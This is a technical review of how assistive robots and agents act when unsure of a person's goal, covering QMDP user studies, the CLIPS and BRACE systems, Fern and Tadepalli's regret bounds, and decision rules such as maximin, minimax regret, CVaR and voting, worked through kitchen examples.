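Javdani and colleagues' system recalculates the averages 50 times a second. To make this possible, it works out the action values for each goal as if the person will let go of the joystick and the robot will finish the task alone. It can then score the rest of the task with a simple formula based on distance. This simplification also means the action values don't depend on a model of how the person will steer, although the system's estimate of each goal's probability still does.

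A person's goal can be reached in several ways. For example, a hand can grasp a ball from many angles, and the person may not care which. The system computes the cost of each grasp and uses the lowest as the cost of the goal, so it averages over objects but not over grasps.

The system updates its belief about the person's goal only from the joystick, because the robot causes part of the hand's motion. Suppose the cup is a likely goal and the robot moves towards it. If the robot then counted that motion as evidence, it would become more confident about the cup and push harder towards it, even if the person had done nothing.

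### Grasping and feeding

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* first tested the method with ten people who had experience in robotics but had not used the system. They steered a robot arm with two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped each object once with QMDP and once with a predict-then-act system. QMDP was significantly faster and needed less joystick movement.

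However, the participants didn't like QMDP more. On a scale from 1 (prefer predict-then-act) to 7 (prefer QMDP), their average rating was 2.9, which wasn't a statistically significant preference with ten people. They did feel significantly more in control with predict-then-act. One participant got faster with practice but still disliked the feeling that QMDP had "a mind of its own".

The recordings suggest one reason for the disagreement. Some of the people who preferred QMDP let the robot control most of the movement and used the joystick only to correct it. Those who preferred predict-then-act often pushed against QMDP's movements, which suggests the robot was approaching the object in a way they wouldn't have chosen. Averaging over goals doesn't prevent this, because the robot can identify the right goal and still take a path the person doesn't want.

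The feeding study was larger and its task was harder. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analyzed data from 22. Participants positioned a fork above one of three bites of food. Their joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so they had to press a button to switch between three modes. Each person tried each of four methods five times: steering without help, predict-then-act, QMDP, and a fully automatic robot that chose the bite itself.

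People succeeded more often with QMDP than with predict-then-act or no help. They also finished faster, switched modes less and moved the joystick less. Eight of the 22 people never switched modes while using QMDP. Positioning the fork took an average of 18.5 seconds with QMDP, which was less than the average time predict-then-act took to reach its confidence threshold. Predict-then-act was not significantly better than no help on success rate, completion time or mode switches.

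These figures come from one version of predict-then-act, in which confidence depended on the distance to the nearest target and was zero until the robot came close enough. A version that used the goals' probabilities might have started helping earlier. It would still have had to wait until one of the three bites was clearly the most likely, while QMDP could turn the fork downwards at once because every bite required that.

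This time, people liked QMDP significantly more than predict-then-act and ranked it higher, even though they again felt less in control. Javdani and colleagues attribute the change to when the tedious part of each task occurred. Grasping needed little rotation, and predict-then-act could handle that rotation near the end, once the hand was close to the object. In the feeding task, people had to turn the fork before anything else, which meant switching modes repeatedly. They seem to have accepted less control to avoid that work.

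Full automation was the fastest method, but participants tended to rank it below steering without help. One of them complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". With QMDP, if the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it. The error was the same under every goal on the list, so averaging over goals did not reduce it.

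### Wrapping gifts

In the third study, the person and the robot worked side by side instead of controlling the same arm. The person tied a ribbon around each of four boxes on a table, and the robot stamped each one with a marker. They could work in any order but not on the same box at the same time, so the robot needed to guess which box the person would choose and pick another.

If the person is about to wrap either the first or the second box, stamping the third helps either way, so the robot doesn't need to find out which one they will wrap. For each box the person might choose, QMDP takes the lowest cost of stamping any remaining box, then averages these costs, weighted by probability.

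Javdani and colleagues compared QMDP with a predict-then-act robot, which committed to a box once its confidence reached 50%, and with a robot that stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. They recruited 28 people and excluded two for not following the instructions.

| Robot's method | Robot's time (seconds) | Time until both finished (seconds) | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 46.4 | 58.6 | 12 of 26 |
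| Predict-then-act | 56.7 | 60.6 | 8 of 26 |
| QMDP | 64.6 | 65.9 | 0 of 26 |

QMDP avoided all collisions, but its total time was significantly longer than that of either alternative. The people took about the same time to do their own part with all three methods. They stood idle for 0.46 seconds with QMDP and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order, a small difference in a task of about a minute.

The comparison of times isn't entirely fair, because the other two robots used a more advanced motion planner, while QMDP kept recalculating and so moved more slowly. A faster implementation of QMDP might close the gap. But planning the whole movement in advance is easier for a robot that has already chosen its target, so the speed advantage is partly a real benefit of committing to one goal.

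Participants rated the three robots about equally, and gave lower ratings after a collision. Across the three studies, people leaned towards predict-then-act for grasping, favored QMDP for feeding and had no clear preference for gift-wrapping. Averaging over goals accounts only for what the designers put in the cost function. In these studies the cost function was based on distance and left out the loss of control that some participants minded.

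### Adding instructions to the evidence

QMDP needs a belief and an action value for each goal, and the belief can come from any source. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to a person who both acts and gives instructions. Its system, CLIPS, is meant for requests that are ambiguous on their own, such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys.

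CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both partners, carries out their own part and mentions some of the rest. For each candidate goal, it works out such a plan and the short commands the person might give under it. A language model then estimates the probability of the person's actual words given each command. CLIPS combines this with the probability of the person's actions under the same plan to form a belief about the goal. It uses this belief to average each action's value over the goals, then takes the action with the best average.

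Like the robot arm, CLIPS must not treat its own behavior as evidence about the person's goal. Tan and colleagues note that an assistant could otherwise conclude, because it has not moved so far, that the person's goal is one they need no help with. CLIPS avoids this by updating only on the person's words and actions.

One of the CLIPS test problems is close to the two-goal geometry. In a puzzle with colored gems behind locked doors, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors, and the person could be after the blue gem or the green one. Only one of the doors leads to both gems, so CLIPS unlocks that one. In another problem, three gems remain plausible goals after the person has moved and spoken. CLIPS still picks the right key to fetch, because the same key is useful for all three.

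Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 of these puzzles, each with four possible goals, and on 25 problems in a simulated household with six or twelve possible goals. They compared it with systems that used only the person's words, used only the person's actions, or followed the instruction literally. The table gives the average probability that each system assigned to the true goal and the length of its plan relative to CLIPS's plan.

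| System | True goal, puzzles | True goal, household | Plan length, puzzles | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal instruction | – | – | 1.54 to 1.55 | 1.48 |

In the puzzles, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of only 0.74, yet 97% of the keys and doors it chose were the right ones. Choosing the right help is easier than identifying the goal when several goals call for the same help. Similarly, 100 human raters gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and 83% of their choices of help were right. CLIPS's choices of help correlated with the raters' average choices at 0.96.

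The results are better evidence for combining words with actions than for averaging over goals. CLIPS wasn't compared with a version of itself that acted only on the most likely goal, so the tests can't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of better beliefs about the goal. The people whose plans the assistant helped complete were simulated, and they followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes.

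CLIPS also needs a complete list of goals in advance, and in the tests it stopped updating its belief about the person's goal before it began to help. QMDP's assumption that the goal will soon be known was therefore false throughout, but CLIPS still chose well. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant can't plan to ask a question, and they suggest adding this ability for cases where uncertainty is high.

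### Does more uncertainty call for less help?

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, January 2026) seems to contradict the two-goal geometry. It presents a proof that the best level of assistance falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and it recommends minimal help while the person's intention is ambiguous.

Their system, BRACE, mixes the person's input with the movement of an automatic expert:

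movement = (1 − γ) × person's input + γ × expert's movement

The level of assistance, γ, runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the expert does. For each goal, a small increase in γ brings some gain or loss. At the best level of γ, these gains and losses average out to zero across the goals, weighted by their probabilities. Farhadi and colleagues then ask what happens when the true goal becomes more probable and the others become equally less so. They find that the best γ rises if the following difference is positive:

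(gain from more help under the true goal) − (average gain over all goals)

Farhadi and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that this difference is positive, and call the assumption "Expert Efficiency". It is reasonable when helping with one goal gets in the way of the others. If there is one goal on each side of the hand, moving one unit towards the true goal gains one unit, while the average gain over the two goals is zero. The difference is one, so the robot should help more as it becomes more certain, as QMDP does in that layout.

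When both goals are ahead, moving forward brings the hand equally close to both. The gain under the true goal then equals the average gain, so the best level of help doesn't depend on the belief. The theorem doesn't apply here because its assumption is false. If the goals overlap only partly, the difference between the two gains may be positive but small, and uncertainty is then a reason to reduce help only slightly.

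The proof also applies only when probability moves towards the true goal. A robot can become more certain of the wrong goal, and then more help would make things worse.

Farhadi and colleagues tested BRACE with twelve people who steered a cursor around obstacles to targets. The success rate was 98.3% with BRACE, compared with 72.1% without help and 92.5% with the best of the other automatic methods. The average level of assistance rose from 0.28 at the start of a trial to 0.74 as the goal became clearer, which Farhadi and colleagues see as confirming their prediction.

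But BRACE learned this pattern from a reward that favors it. The reward includes a penalty for helping far from the targets, a penalty that grows with the square of γ, and a bonus for helping near the predicted target. A system trained this way would tend to help little at the start even if early help were useful. The study didn't include QMDP, so it can't show whether holding back early is better than moving towards several targets at once.

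In the feeding study, a designer who followed the January 2026 advice would have withheld help exactly when people had to turn the fork. The advice fits better where people mind losing control, as in the grasping study. But that is a reason to include loss of control as a drawback when evaluating each action, and it would then count against help at any level of certainty.

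## What can be proved about helping one step at a time

The studies of QMDP tested it with a few dozen people on particular tasks. A proof can cover every task that fits a model, but the model has to be simple enough to analyze. In 2010, Fern and Tadepalli proved that choosing the best help for a hidden goal is extremely hard in general. They then found a restricted version of the problem in which a very simple policy makes few mistakes.

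### Why the general problem is hard

The general model is the hidden-goal process, in which the assistant sees everything except the person's goal. The assistant also knows how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, what reward each action brings, and how a person with any given goal behaves in each state.

Fern and Tadepalli ask whether the assistant has a policy that earns at least a given average reward within a given number of steps. They prove that this question is *PSPACE-complete*, even if the outcome of every action is certain. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that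 one exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The person and the assistant take turns setting yes-or-no variables, and the person chooses by tossing a coin. Each possible goal is a condition on the variables, such as "the first is yes or the third is no". The pair earns a reward of 1 if the person's condition holds at the end. To be certain of the reward, the assistant has to satisfy every condition at once, however the coin lands. Deciding whether the assistant can do this was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

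The result rules out a fast method that works for every hidden-goal process, unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved fast. Helping in a particular kitchen may still be easy. In the puzzle, the person's actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and Fern and Tadepalli call such cases "quite pathological".

### Help that the person can ignore

Their restricted model is the *helper action MDP*. For each action the person can take, the assistant has one matching action, such as opening a door before the person walks through it. In each state, one or more of the person's actions are acceptable, meaning they are good ways to pursue the person's goal without help. If the assistant's action matches an acceptable action, the person always takes that acceptable action and the pair earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise, the person chooses an acceptable action and the pair earns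 nothing for that step.

A file dialog that suggests folders is roughly like this. A good suggestion saves a few clicks, and the user can ignore a bad one.

An assistant that knew the goal would earn the bonus at every step, so regret is the number of times the person rejects the assistant's action. Finding the policy with the lowest average regret is still PSPACE-complete if the world responds to actions partly by chance. Fern and Tadepalli therefore looked for a policy that is simple to compute and never much worse than the best.

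### Why the rejections soon stop

Their *myopic policy* looks only one step ahead. It keeps a list of the goals that are consistent with everything the person has done, and it chooses the action a that maximizes

P(C ∩ G(s, a))

Here C is the set of goals still on the list, and G(s, a) is the set of goals for which a is acceptable in state s. P is the sum of the initial probabilities of the goals in a set. The policy removes goals that the person's behavior rules out but doesn't otherwise reweight those that remain.

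Under this rule, an action scores highly if it suits many goals, so the assistant hedges. Suppose a corridor leads past 15 rooms to a sixteenth at the end. At each of the first 15, the assistant can open either the door into the room or the door that leads further along the corridor. The person is almost equally likely to be heading for any of the 16 rooms, with nearer rooms slightly more likely.

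A predict-then-act assistant always opens the door into the next room, because that is the most likely remaining destination. Someone walking to the last room rejects its help 15 times, and the average over all the rooms is about 7.5. The myopic policy opens the corridor door, which is the right door for every remaining room except the next one. The person rejects its help at most once, because turning into a room reveals the goal.

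In general, a rejection gives the assistant two pieces of information. The goal can't be one for which the assistant's action was acceptable, since the person would have taken it. It must also be one for which the person's actual choice was acceptable. Together, these facts remove at least half of the probability left on the list:

- If the assistant's action suited at least half of the remaining probability, the rejection removes all of that.
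- If it suited less than half, the person's choice also suited less than half, because otherwise the assistant would have chosen that action. Only goals that the person's choice suited can remain.

After n rejections, the goals on the list therefore have a total starting probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g never leaves the list, so this total can't fall below P(g), and the number of rejections is at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging over the goals gives Fern and Tadepalli's bound for every helper action MDP:

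expected regret ≤ H(P) = Σ P(g) × log₂(1/P(g))

H(P) is the *entropy* of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the goal is at the start. It is zero if the goal is certain and highest if all goals are equally likely. The formula doesn't include the number of steps, so the bound is the same for a task of ten steps or a thousand.

With 16 equally likely goals, the entropy is log₂ 16 = 4. The first rejection leaves at most eight goals, the second four, the third two and the fourth one. The assistant then knows the goal and makes no more mistakes. The logarithm has base 2 because each rejection at least halves the number of goals left.

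Fern and Tadepalli also show that no assistant can do much better in every case. Suppose the 16 goals lie at the ends of a path that forks four times, with two branches at each fork. Both branches are always equally likely, so any assistant is wrong half the time and has an average regret of 2. With the myopic policy, the person rejects the help at all four forks one time in 16. The gap between this average of 2 and the general bound of 4 was still an open problem when Fern and colleagues published the longer version in 2014.

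If each state and goal allows only one acceptable action, the myopic policy is optimal on average. The assistant's choice then doesn't affect what the person does next or what the assistant learns, so planning further ahead doesn't help. Planning can help when several actions are acceptable, because the assistant's action may lead the person to choose one that reveals more about the goal.

### Starting without probabilities

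The bound above assumes that the assistant knows how probable each goal is at the start. If it uses estimates P′ instead, the bound becomes

expected regret ≤ H(P) + KL(P ‖ P′) = Σ P(g) × log₂(1/P′(g))

The added term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimates are from the true probabilities. It can be large if the assistant is wrongly confident. An assistant that gives the true goal a probability of 1 in 1,000 may get up to nine rejections, and one that gives it a probability of zero has no guarantee.

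An assistant with no information is safest treating all the goals as equally likely and choosing the action that suits the most remaining goals. It then receives at most log₂ |G| rejections in every episode, where |G| is the number of goals, whatever their true probabilities. With a thousand goals, that means at most 9 rejections, and with a million, at most 19.

For four goals with the kitchen's probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy bound on the average number of rejections is 1.85. The variant guarantees at most two rejections every time without using the probabilities. Good probability estimates help more when a few goals are much more likely than the rest.

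### When wrong help does harm

The number of rejections counted in the proof equals the regret only if wrong help is harmless. Suppose the person is either making tea (with probability 0.98) or repairing the kettle (0.02). The assistant can switch the kettle on or hand over a screwdriver. The right choice saves a minute, but switching the kettle on during a repair delays the person by 300 minutes.

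| Assistant's action | Tea (0.98) | Repair (0.02) | Average payoff | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the kettle on | 1 | -300 | -5.02 | 6.02 |
| Hand over the screwdriver | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The entropy of these probabilities is 0.14. If switching the kettle on during a repair were harmless, its payoff in that case would be zero and its average regret would be 0.02, well within the bound. With the harm included, the myopic policy still switches the kettle on because that action suits the more likely goal, and its regret is 6.02. Even the best action in the table has a regret of 0.98, so no assistant could meet the bound.

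If every wrong action carries the same fixed penalty c and has no other effect, multiplying the bound by 1 + c keeps it valid. Here that gives 301 × 0.14, or about 43 minutes, which is too loose to be useful. This correction isn't enough if wrong help changes the task. For example, if opening the wrong door permanently locks the right one, the person may take longer over every later step, so the loss from a single mistake can grow with the length of the task.

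For the general hidden-goal process, Fern and colleagues use QMDP, which accounts for such costs, but they have no comparable bound for it. They claim only that a wrong suggestion adds no *physical* cost, since the user still has to read a suggested folder before ignoring it.

### When the person's response is less clear

The proof also assumes that the person is competent, recognizes good help, and always accepts it. If the person opens a door out of habit when the assistant has already opened another good one, the assistant would remove the true goal from its list.

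An assistant can sometimes learn from a person who isn't competent. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning which of several options is good. One simple habit is to stay with an option after it gives a reward and switch after it doesn't. Each choice then reveals whether the last one was rewarded, so an assistant that knows about this habit can do as well as an optimal learner that sees the rewards directly. But an assistant that assumes the person already knows the best option would draw very different conclusions from the same choices.

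Evidence can also be noisy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026) model a robot that is helping a person while a brain-signal decoder guesses the person's goal at each step. The robot acts on whichever goal is currently most probable, and each step spent on the wrong goal adds regret. If the decoder's guesses follow a different pattern for every goal, the expected total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. If two goals produce exactly the same pattern, regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, no matter how accurate the decoder is otherwise.

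Noise can make the fixed limit much higher. With two equally likely goals, one noise-free rejection identifies the right one. If the robot instead relies on a decoder that is right 70% of the time, the limit under Kim and colleagues' formula is an average of 11 steps on the wrong goal.

In one simulation, five decoders each identified the correct goal out of four half the time, but they confused different goals. Their total regret over 600 steps ranged from 22.7 to 162.6. In another comparison, using one person's brain recordings, two decoders were both right 35.1% of the time on validation data, yet one led to 9.6 times as much regret as the other on new data. This comparison is less convincing because the decoder with less regret was also more accurate on the new data, at 48.3% against 34.7%.

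In the helper action model, two goals that always have the same acceptable actions are impossible to tell apart but never require different help. The result about indistinguishable goals doesn't cover them, because it assumes that acting on the wrong goal is always worse than acting on the right one.

### Learning to work together

Fern and Tadepalli's assistant can rule goals out because the person keeps the same goal. If the goal can change every time, the assistant can instead learn how this person's actions relate to what they want. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published learning algorithms for this situation, which they model as a repeated game with a shared reward.

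The person's policy assigns an action to each goal, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each of the person's actions. With 16 goals, four actions for the person and ten for the assistant, there are 4¹⁶ × 10⁴, or about 43 trillion, possible pairs of policies. Two partners who learn separately have to find a good pair without testing them all. The assistant can learn only from the person's actions and the resulting rewards.

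The person's algorithm plans a policy for both partners, carries out the person's half and rarely changes the plan. The assistant's algorithm keeps a separate record for each of the person's actions, learns from the rewards which response works best, and adapts quickly when the plan changes. Total regret is then at most the regret of the person's algorithm plus the reward the pair loses while the assistant adapts to each new plan.

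Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this pair's average reward per round eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the partners agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new plan through a sequence of actions, the total shortfall grows only roughly as √T.

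These rates describe the very long run. The formulas depend on the number of actions and contain an unstated constant. If that constant is 1, the guarantee for four and ten actions gives no useful bound until the partners have played several trillion rounds, or several hundred million if they share a code. The algorithms may learn much faster in practice, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the bounds may depend more heavily on the number of actions than necessary.

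The assistant can use any learning algorithm that adapts quickly enough, but the guarantee also requires the person to choose their actions by running an optimization algorithm. Few people would do that, so the theorem applies more directly to two machines than to a machine helping a person.

### Where the 63% comes from

The assistant's policy gives the person something like a menu. Each item pairs one of the person's own actions with the assistant's response to it, and the person picks the best item for their current goal. A good menu has something useful for as many goals as possible. The more items it already has, the less another one adds, a property called *submodularity*.

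The planner first works with fractional menus, in which an action can bring several responses, each with a share, because these are much easier to optimize. But the assistant can give only one response at a time, so the planner then picks one response for each action at random, according to the shares.

Suppose k items are useful for a goal, and each belongs to a different action and has a share of 1/k. The shares add up to one, so the goal counts as fully served in the fractional menu. If the planner makes each pick independently, it misses all k items with probability (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This is 0.25 for two items and 0.32 for four, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as k grows. In the worst case, the final menu therefore keeps about 63% of the fractional menu's value.

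Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, given a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. Their proof uses games in which the person's action is only a signal and each response satisfies a set of goals. A person with k signals can prompt at most k different responses, so finding the best pair of policies means choosing k sets that together cover as many goals as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve many other problems that seem to have no fast solution. This limit concerns large games, and for four goals in a kitchen a computer can try every menu.

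The positive results also require that the sequence of goals doesn't depend on what the partners do. Suppose an opponent can choose each new goal after studying how the partners have played. Because the partners choose their policies separately, if there are more goals than signals, the opponent can always find a goal that the partners will get right at most half the time. With two signals and three goals, the average regret is then at least one sixth of the maximum reward per round, however long the partners practice.

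## Rules that guard against the worst candidate

The expected-value rule lets gains under likely goals make up for losses under unlikely ones. In the kitchen, the robot following this rule boils water, even though a person who wants the cold salad then loses a minute. Other rules give more weight to the goals that an action serves badly, or count every goal equally. The table shows how four of them score the robot's actions, with the third rule set to two levels of caution. Higher is better in every column except largest regret.

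| Assistant's action | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average over worst 10% of cases | Average over worst 30% of cases | Goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the tea set | -2 | 7 | -2 | -2.0 | 1 |
| Boil water | -1 | 5 | -1 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Clear the counter | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

### The best worst payoff

*Maximin* takes the action whose worst payoff is highest. If U(a, g) is the payoff of action a when the goal is g, the rule is:

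choose a to maximize [min over g of U(a, g)]

Clearing the counter saves two minutes whatever the person wants, and no other action is sure to save any time, so the robot clears the counter. If the robot considers only the three most likely goals, it leaves out the salad. Boiling water then saves five minutes under every remaining goal, so the robot boils water instead.

The formula contains no probabilities, which is an advantage when the assistant has nothing to base them on. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, studied a robot in this position. Its designer writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and has in mind maps with only dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which the designer never thought about. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants:

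P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward that the robot would earn on the designer's maps by following the written reward, and β sets how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot learns something about grass from the written reward, but the designer's maps had no lava, so a true reward that punishes lava explains the written one just as well as a true reward that ignores it.

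Averaging would ignore the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over possible rewards gives the same plan as using the single average reward, and for lava that average could easily be near zero. Their robot instead samples possible rewards and looks for the route with the best worst-case result across the sample.

In an experiment on inverse reward design, the designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot drove onto lava less often with inverse reward design than when it took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 numerical readings for each cell. The task was much harder for all methods when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target.

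A preliminary comparison favored picking the worst reward separately for each step over picking one for the whole route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because a single sampled reward for the whole route would have to be pessimistic about every type of terrain at once. But the step-by-step version can reject good plans. Suppose the first step of a plan saves three minutes if the person wants tea and loses one if they want salad, and the second step does the reverse. The whole plan saves two minutes either way, but the step-by-step score is a loss of two, because the first step is scored as if the person wants salad and the second as if they want tea.

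### The smallest possible regret

Maximin can also fail because of a goal that the assistant can't affect. Suppose the person may be about to leave for work, in which case every action the robot takes saves zero minutes. The worst payoff for clearing the counter then falls from two to zero, so maximin rates it no higher than waiting.

*Minimax regret* avoids this problem by comparing regrets instead of payoffs:

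choose a to minimize [max over g of (max over b of U(b, g) − U(a, g))]

In the kitchen example, every action has zero regret if the person is leaving for work, so that goal doesn't affect the choice. Boiling water has the smallest maximum regret, 5 minutes, which occurs if the person wants tea. Whichever listed goal is the true one, no other action would have saved over 5 minutes more than boiling water.

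*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applied the rule to planning problems in which each reward is known only to lie between two bounds. The program asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain reward is at least 5, and each answer halves an interval. It mostly asks about wide intervals that matter for the current policy or for the rival policy that would cause the most regret.

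They tested it on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, so 50 unknown rewards. On average, the program needed fewer than 100 questions to reach a maximum regret of zero, which proves that the policy is optimal. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length, so the program had found the best policy while most of the rewards were still very uncertain.

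In a second test, the program divided computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. It asked questions about 12% of the combinations when it used minimax regret, compared with 68% when it used maximin with the same method of choosing questions. In the random problems, the minimax regret version asked more informative questions, so it soon did better than the maximin version even on worst-case payoff, which maximin is supposed to maximize.

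Minimax regret takes more computation, however. Regan and Boutilier could solve only small problems exactly, though an approximation kept the average error well under 10%. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, another paper from 2012, notes that direct computation is often infeasible when there are many possible decisions and payoffs.

Minimax regret also has an advantage in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that always runs there does nearly as well on average as one that looks for cheese. They prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, training that gets close to the best average performance can produce the corner-seeking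 mouse. Training that gets equally close to minimax regret can't produce it, because one such maze is enough to give that mouse a large regret.

But their worst case is the worst maze, and the true goal is known during training. An assistant that doesn't know the person's goal can't train on a reward for reaching it. The result supports giving weight to rare cases, as the rule does, but doesn't show that the rule picks the most helpful action.

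Minimax regret guards against missed opportunities but can still allow harm. For example, boiling water wastes a minute if the person wants salad. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that a decision that minimizes regret can give less protection in the worst case than optimizing for the predicted case. Keeping regret low everywhere may mean giving up savings in bad scenarios to gain more in good ones.

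Adding an action that the robot doesn't take can also change which action the rule selects. Suppose the robot could also get out a salad bowl, which saves nine minutes if the goal is the salad and wastes two otherwise. The best payoff for the salad is now nine, so the maximum regret for boiling water rises to 10. The maximum regret is 12 for getting out the salad bowl and still 8 for clearing the counter. The robot therefore clears the counter, although it would have boiled water if it had no salad bowl. The expected-value rule isn't affected, because the averages for boiling water and clearing the counter stay the same and the salad bowl's average is only −0.9.

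### Averaging over the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average payoff over the worst share of cases, where someone chooses the share. At 100% it is the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst payoff. For a share q, the formula is:

CVaR(a) = max over σ of [σ − (1/q) × Σ P(g) × max(0, σ − U(a, g))]

The best value of σ is the payoff at the boundary of the worst share. For boiling water, the worst 30% of cases are the salad, with probability 0.1, plus 0.2 of probability from cases where boiling saves five minutes. So the best σ is 5, and the formula gives 5 − 0.6/0.3 = 3 minutes.

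A simpler definition averages all payoffs at or below the boundary. That works for smooth distributions but not for a short list of goals. Here it would include all the cases where boiling saves five minutes, so it would give 4.4, the ordinary average.

Clearing the counter saves two minutes in every case, so its CVaR is always two minutes. This is higher than the CVaR of boiling water over the worst 10% of cases, equal to it over the worst 20% and lower over the worst 30%. More generally, if salad has probability p and the CVaR covers the worst share q of cases, where q is at least p, then the CVaR of boiling water is 5 − 6p/q minutes. Boiling water therefore has the higher CVaR whenever p is less than half of q.

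Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine CVaR with the ordinary average:

score = λ × average + (1 − λ) × CVaR

When λ = 1, this is the expected-value rule, and when λ = 0, the score depends only on the worst cases. If the worst cases are the worst 10%, boiling water scores higher than clearing the counter in the kitchen example when λ is above about 0.56.

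Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory machine that ages in four stages. At each stage, the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Replacing parts is expensive, while doing nothing is cheap on average but could be very expensive, especially when the machine is old. They drew 2,000 possible sets of costs and used the worst 1% for the CVaR.

With λ = 1, the best policy never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Intermediate settings gave up a little of the average result for a large improvement in the worst cases. Doing nothing was the risky choice in this experiment, so caution doesn't always mean doing nothing. The experiment took the beliefs about costs as given, so it doesn't show how well the method works when those beliefs are wrong.

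The method is fairly fast, taking about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 cells. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extends it to continuous movements and to situations where the effects of actions aren't known in advance.

### A vote among the goals

In the simplest vote, each goal on the list counts as one vote for its best action. Boiling water wins in the kitchen with two votes, from coffee and soup:

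votes for a = number of goals g for which U(a, g) is highest

A vote needs only the best action for each goal, not the payoffs. But the result depends heavily on how the list of goals is written. If tea appears under three wordings, fetching the tea set gets three votes and wins. Weighting the votes by probability prevents this, as long as tea's probability is split among the three wordings. Boiling water then wins with 0.5, against 0.4 for fetching the tea set and 0.1 for clearing the counter.

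A weighted vote, like a predict-then-act assistant, can only choose an action that is best under at least one candidate goal, so it can't choose the mixed batch of paperclips and staples. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) found the same weakness in Nash voting, a more elaborate system they designed for a machine that is unsure which of several moral theories is right. Each theory gets the same budget to spend on votes for and against actions, and the machine weights those votes by how probable it considers the theory.

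Budgets are meant to let a theory save its votes for decisions that matter to it. In practice, a theory with a slight preference may use its whole budget on its favorite option, so compromises can still lose. A theory with a lot at stake may also have no more influence than one with little at stake.

### Why the length of the list matters more

The table shows what the robot does under each rule when it keeps only the k likeliest goals.

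| Rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Tea set | Boil water | Boil water | Boil water |
| Maximin | Tea set | Boil water | Boil water | Clear counter |
| Minimax regret | Tea set | Boil water | Boil water | Boil water |
| CVaR, worst 10% | Tea set | Boil water | Boil water | Clear counter |
| Unweighted vote | Tea set | Tie: tea set or boil water | Boil water | Boil water |
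| Weighted vote | Tea set | Tea set | Boil water | Boil water |

Under the expected-value rule, the average loss from dropping unlikely goals is at most e × W. Maximin and minimax regret don't limit a rare goal's effect in this way. Adding salad to the possible goals makes a maximin assistant clear the counter, whether the salad's probability is 0.1 or one in a million. Clearing the counter then saves almost everyone two minutes instead of five.

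Under these two rules, probabilities matter only when the assistant decides which goals to list. The cut-off for that list therefore determines how cautious the assistant is, as well as saving computation. If a language model proposes the goals, one far-fetched goal can change the action as much as a likely one.

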